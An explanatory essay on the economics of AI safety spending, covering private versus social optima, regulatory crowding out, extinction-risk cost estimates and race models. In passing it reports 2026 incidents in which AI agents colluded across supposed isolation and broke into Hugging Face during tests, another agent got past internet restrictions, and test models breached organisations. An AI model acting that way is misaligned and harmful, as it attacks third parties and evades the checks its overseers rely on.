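# How mandatory regulation changes what AI firms choose to spend on safety, and the gap to the social optimum

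## Private and social safety spending, and three regulatory regimes

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems spend part of their budgets making those systems less likely to do harm. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, guard them against theft and hire researchers to study how they fail. For most of the field's history, each company decided how much to spend. Laws in the United States and the European Union now affect some of that choice, and several proposals would go much further.

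Economists studied the same problem in factories, medicines and nuclear power long before AI. An unregulated company spends on safety until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. This is usually less than is best for society, because much of the harm from an accident falls on people with no stake in the company. A legal requirement can correct this, but it changes nothing if the company was already spending that much, and in some cases it wastes money or leads another company to spend less.

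Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that a firm uses to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. The private optimum is the level of safety spending that maximises the firm's own expected profit. The social optimum is the level that minimises the sum of safety spending and expected harm to everyone, including the firm. The private-social gap is the social optimum minus the firm's actual safety spending. For an unregulated firm that pursues only profit, this equals the social optimum minus the private optimum.

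### Why a firm spends on safety, and why it stops early

A firm that cares about nothing but profit still has reasons to avoid accidents. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name the main ones. Customers who can see that a product is unsafe pay less for it or go elsewhere, accidents damage the firm's reputation, and victims and regulators can take it to court. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a homely case: a travel agency installs a chatbot, the chatbot hands out unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will pay for some extra safety training to prevent that. A big enough accident also destroys the firm's own property and prospects. Owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits along with its present assets, as Trout (2025), in *When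 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

According to an online essay, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, AI companies fund safety until the last dollar brings them the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent on making their systems more capable. They count harm to other people only to the extent that it leads to lost sales, damages or fines for the company.

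Firms often don't bear the harm their products cause. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. Askell and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. When a court buys software that predicts reoffending, the software's errors harm defendants. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are spread too thinly to trace to one firm. Harm can also fall on future generations, who cannot sue the firm or switch to a competitor.

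The gap varies with the kind of accident. Where customers are the only victims and can judge the danger, a well-functioning market can bring spending close to the social optimum. Trout even reports economic models in which firms selling similar products overspend on safety to win each other's customers. Market pressure is much weaker when the victims are outsiders. In one of Trout's examples, an AI model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Because the model has not yet been sold, it has no customers who could respond by leaving.

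Another problem with safety research is that rivals can copy it. This makes it what economists call a public good: many people can use it at once, and its producer cannot easily exclude or charge them. A firm that discovers a better way to detect deception in a model pays the whole cost, and once the method is known, its competitors get it for very little. Some safety work avoids this problem because it immediately improves the firm's own product. Trout's example is the steady refinement of training on human feedback. He suspects that firms spend too little on exploratory research, which might yield a different way of building safe systems, but he infers this from how such research works and has no measurement of the shortfall.

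Reputation can work the same way. If customers judge the AI industry as a whole, a careless developer benefits from the reputation that careful ones paid to build, and a disaster at one developer hurts them all.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the formal argument for benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, but the argument does not depend on anything specific to them. A private producer captures only a fraction α of a valid test's value to society. It compares its costs with that fraction, so it stops investing sooner than a planner who counts the whole value.

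### A worked example

The firm in this example is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. None of them is an estimate for a real developer. Suppose that the probability of a serious accident depends on safety spending x as follows:

p(x) = p₀ · exp(−x/s)

Here p₀ = 1% is the probability of an accident if the firm spends nothing on safety, and s = $0.2bn measures how expensive safety is. Each $0.14bn of spending halves the probability. An accident would cost the firm L = $100bn and society as a whole, including the firm, H = $1,000bn.

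The set-up follows Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a general model of accidents in which a party weighs the cost of care against the harm it expects to pay for. The firm minimises x + p(x)·L. One more dollar of safety spending saves it (p₀L/s)·exp(−x/s) dollars of expected loss. It goes on spending until that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which happens at

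x = s · ln(p₀L/s)

With no safety spending, the expected loss p₀L is 1% of $100bn, or $1bn. Dividing this by s ($0.2bn) gives 5, so the private optimum is s·ln(5), or $0.32bn. The social optimum uses H in place of L, which raises the ratio to 50 and optimal spending to s·ln(50), or $0.78bn. The gap is s·ln(H/L) = s·ln(10), or $0.46bn. In the terms of *The Benchmark Ceiling*, this firm bears a fraction α = 0.1 of the harm, so the gap is s·ln(1/α).

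Moving from the private optimum to the social optimum would cut the accident probability from 0.2% to 0.02%. It would also cut the total cost to society, meaning safety spending plus expected harm, from $2.32bn to $0.98bn, a saving of $1.34bn. But the firm's own costs would rise from $0.52bn to $0.80bn, so it has no commercial reason to make the move voluntarily.

The firm spends nothing on safety if its own loss from an accident is small enough, here below $20bn, because even the first dollar would then reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. The firm's best choice also depends on what else it could do with the money. The formula assumes that a dollar kept is worth a dollar. If a dollar spent on capabilities would return two, the firm spends $0.18bn on safety and the accident probability is 0.4%.

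Firms underspend even more when they can copy each other's safety research. If five such firms face the same risk and put all their safety spending into research that any of them can use for free, none has a reason to spend more once their combined spending reaches $0.32bn. That is less than a third of the social optimum for the group, which is $1.10bn because the research protects against a possible accident at each of the five firms.

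The exponential formula is convenient, but it probably understates the gap. Under it, a tenfold difference in harm raises the best level of spending by a factor of only 2.4. Tsoy instead assumes that risk falls as a power of the amount of safety data, a curve taken from research on how AI models improve with more training data. The returns to extra spending then diminish more slowly. If doubling the data halves the risk, ten times the harm justifies about 3.2 times the spending.

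### Requirements that replace voluntary spending

A safety minimum is a legal lower limit on safety spending or on the level of safety reached. Voluntary spending is whatever the firm spends beyond what the minimum requires. Suppose the law sets a minimum on spending and, for now, that a required dollar improves safety as much as a voluntary one. The firm's private optimum is still $0.32bn in total, so it spends that amount or the required amount, whichever is larger. Shavell obtains the same result for parties who face both a regulatory standard and liability for harm.

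| Requirement ($bn) | Voluntary spending ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Accident probability | Society's total bill ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.2% | 2.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.2% | 2.32 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.08% | 1.32 |
| 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.02% | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007% | 1.07 |

A requirement of $0.2bn doesn't change the firm's total safety spending. Voluntary spending falls by exactly the amount required, so only the accounting changes. This is called crowding out, a term from the study of government funding. Payne (2009) uses it for a decline in private support when public money arrives, whether dollar for dollar or by less. *On the private provision of public goods* gives a general model of people who contribute to a common good. It shows that a small shift of wealth among the contributors leaves the total unchanged, because they adjust what they give.

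As with a requirement, if a charity gives the firm $0.1bn of research that the firm would otherwise have paid for, the firm cuts its own budget by $0.1bn. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that donors therefore achieve little by funding work that AI companies would soon have done themselves.

A requirement of $0.5bn is binding, meaning that it is higher than what the firm would have chosen to spend. It displaces all $0.32bn of voluntary spending and adds $0.18bn, so crowding out is only partial. Spending is still $0.28bn below the social optimum of $0.78bn. Above that optimum, the firm is overspending from society's point of view. Going from $0.78bn to $1bn costs another $0.22bn and prevents only $0.13bn of expected harm.

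These cases give the three regimes. In the unregulated regime, no rule sets safety spending, and all of it is voluntary. In the partly regulated regime, a rule sets part of the spending and the firm chooses the rest, as it does here for any requirement below the private optimum of $0.32bn. In the fully regulation-mediated regime, the rule determines all of the spending and voluntary spending is zero. The private optimum is the border between the last two regimes. In this simple case, the law has no effect on the firm's safety as long as the firm does more than the law requires.

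An industry can also be partly regulated because a rule binds only some of its firms. A second firm that would lose $400bn in an accident has a private optimum of $0.6bn, so a uniform minimum of $0.5bn binds only the first firm.

### When a required dollar does less work

Required safety spending may well be less effective per dollar than voluntary spending. A firm chooses its own safety projects knowing where its systems are weak, whereas a rule written for a whole industry may require tests for a danger that a given product doesn't pose, or reports that nobody uses. Suppose each required dollar is half as effective as a voluntary one.

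Required spending of $0.5bn then buys as much safety as $0.25bn of the firm's own spending. The firm adds $0.07bn to reach the level of safety it wants. Its total spending rises by $0.25bn, from $0.32bn to $0.57bn, but the accident probability stays at 0.2%. A rise in the industry's safety budget is therefore not enough to show that the rule has reduced risk.

Safety does not improve until the requirement passes $0.64bn, twice the private optimum, where the fully regulation-mediated regime now begins. The first gains are too small to offset the wasted spending, so the total cost to society stays above its unregulated level of $2.32bn until the requirement reaches about $0.74bn. A weak requirement of this half-effective kind is therefore worse than none, though a strong one may still be worthwhile. The best requirement is roughly $1.29bn, which lowers the total cost to $1.69bn, compared with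 $0.98bn at the social optimum.

### Requirements that raise voluntary spending

All the requirements so far were substitutes for voluntary spending, meaning they lowered the return on the firm's next voluntary dollar. A requirement that raises that return is a complement, and it may cause voluntary spending to rise, an effect called crowding in.

The simplest way to raise the firm's safety spending is to make accidents more expensive for it. Suppose a law requires the firm to publish a full account of any serious accident, and the resulting loss of customers would double the firm's own loss from an accident to $200bn. At its old spending level, the next dollar on safety now saves the firm two dollars. It therefore raises its spending by s·ln(2), or $0.14bn, to $0.46bn, which halves the accident probability to 0.1%, although the law sets no safety budget. Multiplying the firm's loss by ten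 would close the gap, but a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, which limits what liability for damages can achieve.

Events can have the same effect without a law. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* claims that companies have seen much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since then. This is plausible and fits the example, in which a higher expected loss raises the private optimum, but the essay gives no spending figures to support it.

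A law that makes safety work more productive can reduce a firm's safety spending, rather than crowd it in, while still making an accident less likely. Suppose the law requires a cheap form of testing that shows the firm exactly where its systems are weak, so that s drops from $0.2bn to $0.1bn and each dollar of safety spending becomes twice as effective. The firm then spends less, $0.23bn, because it removes most of the risk sooner and further spending would achieve little. The accident probability nevertheless falls to 0.1%, the same as under the disclosure law. If safety were much more expensive to begin with, a cheaper method would raise spending.

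Rules of different kinds also interact. On its own, a minimum of $0.4bn binds the firm. With the disclosure law in place it does not, because the firm would spend $0.46bn anyway. This interaction affects how high a minimum should be when firms differ and the regulator cannot tell them apart. In Shavell's numerical example, parties would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best uniform standard, used alone, is $86.12 of care per party. When the standard is combined with fairly strong liability, the best level falls to $70. It then binds only the parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits leads the others to take more care than the standard requires. If liability is weak enough, the best standard returns to $86.12 and binds every party.

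Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, firms can pay for the harm they cause but are unsure what level of care a court will demand, and the efficient regulatory standard is again lower than it would be without liability. Both results depend on some other pressure that makes firms exceed the minimum, so neither means that a low minimum is good in itself.

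### What the example leaves out

The firm in the example has no rivals, and competition can change both what a firm gains from speed and what it loses by being cautious. The example firm also builds and sells its system alone. Many AI products instead involve an upstream developer that builds a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it to a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this arrangement, with the developer investing first and the downstream firm second. Either or both may face a minimum safety requirement, and a requirement on one can change how much the other chooses to spend.

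The example also assumes that a regulator can see what the money buys. Counting invoices is easier than measuring how careful a firm is. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states the risks they test for and what they will do at set danger levels, and a law can require such a document far more easily than it can require the effort behind it. A firm might meet a spending rule by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work, which would leave its real safety spending unchanged.

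Better safeguards may also lead a firm to take more risk. The formula treats p₀ as fixed, but a developer with better safeguards may feel able to release a more powerful system. *Notes on risk compensation* sets out a model in which this response can cancel the benefit of added safety work, or even leave the world less safe than before. A model cannot show how strong the response is in practice.

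The largest omission is uncertainty about the risk. The invented firm knows its p₀ and its s. A firm that believed p₀ was 0.5% when it was really 1% would spend $0.14bn less than its own private optimum. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that both developers and regulators had very limited means of measuring the expected harm of an AI system. Tsoy excludes catastrophes from his model, which covers only smaller, more frequent errors. Trout treats the probability of an AI catastrophe as very uncertain and likely to remain so for some time.

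A regulator who sets a minimum under these conditions will set it too low or too high, and the two errors may not be equally costly. In the example, assuming required spending is fully effective, a minimum $0.28bn below the social optimum costs society $0.34bn more than the optimum would, while one $0.28bn above it costs $0.13bn more. This favours erring on the high side, provided the curve has this shape and the firm stays in business and keeps paying.

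## What AI developers spend without binding rules, against estimates of the social optimum

Measuring the private-social gap for real AI developers requires knowing how much society should want spent on safety and how much the developers do spend. Economists have made serious attempts to estimate the first amount, and their estimates are very large. There is hardly any reliable data on the second.

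### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income should go towards lowering the chance that AI wipes out humanity. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to fight Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many AI researchers think the risk from AI is at least that high.

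His model has one representative person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

Here u is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The chance of extinction is

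δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, so (1 − φ)δ₀ always remains. N people each spend x, and α measures how well the spending works. Apart from the risk that always remains, the curve is the same as the invented firm's, and so is the rule for the optimum. But in Jones's model the people who pay are also the people who would die, so no harm falls on outsiders and the optimum is a social one.

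In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, spending can remove half of it, and the danger arrives in ten years. The value of a statistical life is $10m, a figure that US agencies routinely use when they assess safety rules. It means that people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. The $10m is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones scales it down because people will be ten years older when the danger comes, and he gives no weight to future generations.

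The least certain number is how much risk spending removes. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would halve the removable risk. He cites no data for this, and it is hard to see where any could come from.

Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
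|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
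| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the optimum, as it did for the invented firm. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, people reach a low risk sooner and stop spending at 12.5% of GDP.

Since most of these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5m to $15m. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8%.

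One per cent of American GDP is more than $310bn a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

The zeros come from a simple condition. Let W be the most that people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, and let ξ be the fraction of that risk that a year's GDP would remove. Spending isn't worthwhile when

ξ · T · W < 1

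At the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If either the removable share or the effectiveness were one-fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The same is true if the initial risk is 0.1%. Spending nothing is therefore best only when the risk is low and the tools are poor, or when one of these conditions is extreme.

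### A problem with the size of Jones's figures

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10m value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost the average American about $136,000, based on GDP per head of $86,000. It would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at that value. People would therefore be paying about four times what the protection is worth to them.

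The discrepancy seems to come from the March 2025 draft's equation for the optimum, which counts the risk reduction from ten years of safety work but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of cost are counted, T drops out of the condition above, and optimal spending in the baseline case is zero unless spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 81% of the removable risk. The 8.1% average has the same problem. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

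That claim may still be right, and it can be tested without the equation. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $8,600. At $10m a life, that is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.086 percentage points, or about one in 1,200. Someone who thinks the risk is 1%, and that spending that much ($310bn a year) would remove a tenth of it, should be in favour. The disagreement is then about whether spending on that scale, which no one has tried, would work.

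### The estimate in "The Economics of p(doom)"

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a benevolent planner who must decide whether to allow AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Such AI might raise consumption growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but there is some chance that its goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once. In their preferred case, the planner allows the AI only if that chance is below 0.28%.

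This threshold, the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept, depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number θ, which also measures aversion to risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, based on studies of how individuals behave. With everything else the same, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction at θ = 1, but only about one chance in 87,000 at θ = 2. Nobody knows whether a number estimated from people's ordinary choices about money applies to human extinction, and Growiec and Prettner advise caution on this point.

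They also estimate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk, using θ = 1, which gives the lowest estimates. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. To avoid the far smaller risks they associate with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of AI doom, the planner would still give up more than 10%.

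In an economy that grows by 30% a year, losing 87.5% of consumption sets everyone back by only about seven years, so these percentages are less extreme than they sound. More importantly, they measure what people would pay to remove the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment "colossal", and their numbers do support the view that safety is worth a great deal. But the social optimum also depends on how much each dollar of research reduces the risk. The model doesn't include that relationship, so it can't be used to calculate how much to spend.

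### Objections to the value-of-life method

Both estimates treat extinction as a very large number of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments see it that way, and examines what they spend on another extinction threat, asteroids. She calculates that over ten years, American planetary defence cut the chance of a strike that would kill the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost generously estimated at $3bn. With 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $0.75m per life, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5m. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and other countries spend very little.

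Spending on asteroid defence is low despite public support. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought the agency should stay out of it. Chevalier suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may rely on one another to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems look worse for AI, because the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion and a country that ignores the danger may also gain economically.

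Government spending is ambiguous evidence about the social optimum, because it may reflect what people value or it may be a mistake of the sort that cost-benefit analysis is meant to correct. The interpretation matters a lot. At $0.75m a life, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would not be worthwhile even if it completely eliminated a 1% risk.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that Covid caused deaths that people could count and had measures with a known cost, while both the harm from AI and the remedy are more speculative. He asks whether surveys of AI researchers, a main source for the risk estimates, are biased by how people report small probabilities and by how the questions are framed. He also doubts that safety spending is separate from AI development, because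 most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow development. Part of the cost would then be lost progress, which Jones's x leaves out.

One of his points supports more spending. Jones treats the risk as a known probability, but a planner who knows only its range might prepare for the top of that range.

Another objection is that other uses of the money save more lives. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) notes that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10m in Jones's calculation. (OOMs are orders of magnitude.) This objection is serious for a donor who cares equally about everyone alive. It is weaker for a government that already spends up to $10m to save one of its own citizens from a road accident and wants to treat AI consistently.

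### What developers spend

The same forum post puts worldwide spending on AI safety at just over $100m in 2024. It gives no source for the figure, and its author wrote the post with help from an AI. Growiec and Prettner repeat an older estimate that about $50m was spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and a 2022 estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also cite a finding that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

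None of these figures measures what developers spend on safety. Publication counts leave out unpublished company work, and counts of alignment researchers leave out people who protect models from theft. The dollar figures combine spending by companies, charities and universities, and they cover only catastrophic risks, while safety spending as defined here also includes preventing a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice.

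Even a company that wanted to report its total safety spending honestly would have trouble calculating it, because some safety work also serves other purposes. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A monitoring system may catch ordinary bugs as well as misbehaving agents. The total may be several times larger if the company includes security staff and a share of the computing power used for training, rather than only the teams with "safety" in their names. An auditor can check whether a company has followed a given definition of safety spending, but no standard definition exists.

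Company accounts don't yet show how much AI developers spend on safety. OpenAI confidentially filed draft paperwork for an IPO in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), so outsiders could not read it. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed even how much money it was making. A public prospectus would have to report total research and development costs, but American accounting rules have no separate line for safety, so the prospectus may well not show safety spending.

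Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's nonprofit arm changed its mission statement six times across nine of its published tax forms, and that the 2025 version removed every reference to safety. But a mission statement is weak evidence of how much an organization spends on safety.

Nobody can reliably estimate the size of the gap between private spending and the social optimum, but its direction is clearer. Suppose the estimate of $100m a year is roughly right, and the United States alone raised spending thirtyfold, to $3bn a year. Over ten years, this would cost each American about $88. If a life is valued at $10m, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 110,000. At Chevalier's asteroid value, it would have to lower the chance by at least one in 8,500. Someone could reject Jones's percentages altogether and still think that $3bn a year is too little.

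### What moved voluntary spending in 2026

Without budget figures, the next best evidence is what developers do when safety becomes expensive or something goes wrong. Both happened within a few months in 2026.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version without this pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

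The rewrite fits the account of a firm that spends on safety only while doing so is profitable. Pausing delays a developer, and the delay matters more when a rival is close behind. Models of races between developers formalize this effect. The rewrite may also fit a more generous reading, in which a careful developer thinks pausing won't make the world safer if a less careful one takes the lead. Both readings predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the rewrite which is true of Anthropic.

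ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers, including Anthropic, have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years, and that nothing outside the companies stopped them. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

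OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

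These pauses count as voluntary safety spending because they diverted computers and staff that could have been building better products. The incidents probably raised each company's private optimum, because another accident now looked more likely and more costly.

It is less clear how much safety effort rose. The pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September, one of its agents got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a much broader pause (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved the October release of its next model (Reuters, September 2026). The first round of extra effort had evidently not been enough, though better monitoring might also explain why OpenAI caught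 the problem.

The companies were under government pressure that summer, so their behavior doesn't show that accidents make companies careful without law. ARI reports that in June the Trump administration had effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. A developer that paused in August may have been protecting its reputation with customers or trying to avoid harsher rules, and the events of 2026 can't show which. Other industries offer better evidence for the second motive.

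On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so in principle it doesn't change the level of safety spending that is privately optimal for each company. It could still have some effect if an auditor makes broken promises public, because customers and investors might then punish the companies that broke them. However, Anthropic's pledge to pause was also public, and the company openly dropped it when the competitive disadvantage became too great.

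### Does outside money replace the companies' own?

If companies fund safety only until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of commercial benefit, outside money for similar work mostly replaces their own, as the charity example showed. But a firm can't cut more than it was spending. If outsiders supply the invented firm with $0.5bn of equally useful research, it cuts its own $0.32bn to zero, and total safety research rises by $0.18bn.

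The argument could not have mattered much before 2026, because companies had fairly weak commercial reasons to work on catastrophic risks, so there was little for outsiders to displace. Those reasons are stronger since the Hugging Face break-in. A grant for better monitoring of AI agents, for example, is now more likely to pay for something that OpenAI or Anthropic would have built within months.

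The displacement should also vary with the kind of work. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for long-shot research into entirely different ways of building safe AI, or for methods of checking that countries are keeping to a treaty. They have even less reason to pay for lobbying in favour of rules that would bind them, so outside money in all these areas replaces almost no company spending. Work with the same description may also differ in quality. A company under commercial pressure may settle for a fix that makes a model look safe on the standard tests, while an independent researcher might keep looking for the underlying fault.

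A second, more uncomfortable version of the argument is that visible accidents alarm companies and governments into spending more on safety, so safety work that prevents a small accident also prevents that reaction. If outside researchers had found a way to stop the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI might not have paused in August. This could be true, but it is a poor reason to withhold safety work, because nobody can control how large the accident that happens instead will be.

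No one has tested either version with data. That would take safety budgets from before and after a large outside grant, and the companies don't publish them.

### Do developers already bear the risk of extinction?

Some people argue that private and social interests don't diverge for the worst AI risks. A chemical company that poisons a river harms people downstream and may escape unhurt, but an AI that kills everyone also kills its developers. On this view, a rational and well-informed developer has no reason to race towards its own death. The problem is ignorance, which calls for research into what AI will do to the world rather than a tax on AI or a similar rule.

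The argument is wrong because a developer that would be among the victims still bears only part of the cost. Suppose a developer is worth $1,000bn and has 5,000 employees who each value their own lives at $10m. If it counts all their lives as its own loss, extinction costs it $1,050bn. At the same value per life, the loss of 340 million Americans comes to $3,400,000bn, more than 3,000 times as much. With the curve from the worked example (p₀ = 1%, s = $0.2bn), the developer would spend $0.79bn on safety, while the social optimum would be $2.41bn.

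The risk to an executive's own life is too weak an incentive to raise safety spending to the social optimum. People who value their lives at $10m would accept an extra 1% chance of death for $100,000. A rich executive might want a hundred times as much, or $10m, but the founders of a successful AI company can earn far more than that. At $100,000 each, the same 1% chance costs everyone else in the country $34 trillion.

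Appetite for risk may also differ. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the decision to deploy very powerful AI will fall to a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks. In their model, a decision-maker with risk aversion of θ = 1.5 refuses a 0.3% chance of extinction, while one with θ = 1 accepts a 45% chance.

Jones also describes the developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma with their rivals, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He told Gilson that each one reasons that the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it may be more careful than the others, so it had better stay in the race. Fear of death doesn't change this reasoning, because a developer would not protect itself by stopping. Staff don't protect themselves by quitting either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September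 2026 before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported that month. He gave up money, but if he is right, leaving did not reduce the danger he faces.

As critics point out, a developer that underestimates the risk will spend too little on safety even by its own standards, and a tax on harm won't make a company spend more if it can't foresee the harm. But a company that learns how dangerous its systems are keeps only part of the benefit, since rivals and governments can use the findings too. This weakens its incentive to investigate, so its ignorance is partly another result of the gap between private and social benefits. Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and raises the possibility of taxing the chips used to train AI to fund safety research.

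## Developers racing each other: speed against safety

The hypothetical firm in the worked example cut its safety spending from $0.32bn to $0.18bn when a dollar spent on capabilities would return two. In a race, the return on capabilities spending depends on what rivals do, because a delay hurts a firm more when a rival is close behind. Competition can therefore lower the private optimum for safety spending even when the technology, the danger and the law stay the same.

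### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm has limited resources to spend on speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and on safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

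A small invented race with the same ingredients shows how the incentives work. Its equations and numbers are illustrations and don't come from their paper. Suppose n firms have equal resources, and firm i puts a fraction aᵢ into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of arriving first is its share of everyone's speed. If it does arrive first, the chance of catastrophe is aᵢ, so a firm that spent everything on speed would be certain to cause one. A safe winner gets a prize W, and a catastrophe costs every firm D. Firm i expects

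Uᵢ = [aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)W − D·Σaⱼ²] / Σaⱼ

where the sums run over all the firms. The first term is the prize times the chance of winning it safely. The second is the loss times the chance that anybody causes a catastrophe.

Now suppose all the firms choose the same a, and one of them considers raising it by 1%. It would win (n − 1)/n per cent more often, at its rivals' expense, but its own wins would also become 1% more dangerous. It has no reason to change when these effects balance:

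((n − 1)/n)·(1 − a)·W = a·(W + D)

D does not appear on the left-hand side because taking a win from an equally careless rival transfers the prize without changing the chance of catastrophe. If D equals W, the solution is a = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, which is also the chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm (prize = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
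| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

Dividing the same total resources among more firms raises the risk because each firm can take more wins from the others by speeding up. A firm would have had half of those wins anyway if it were one of two equal firms, but only a tenth if it were one of ten.

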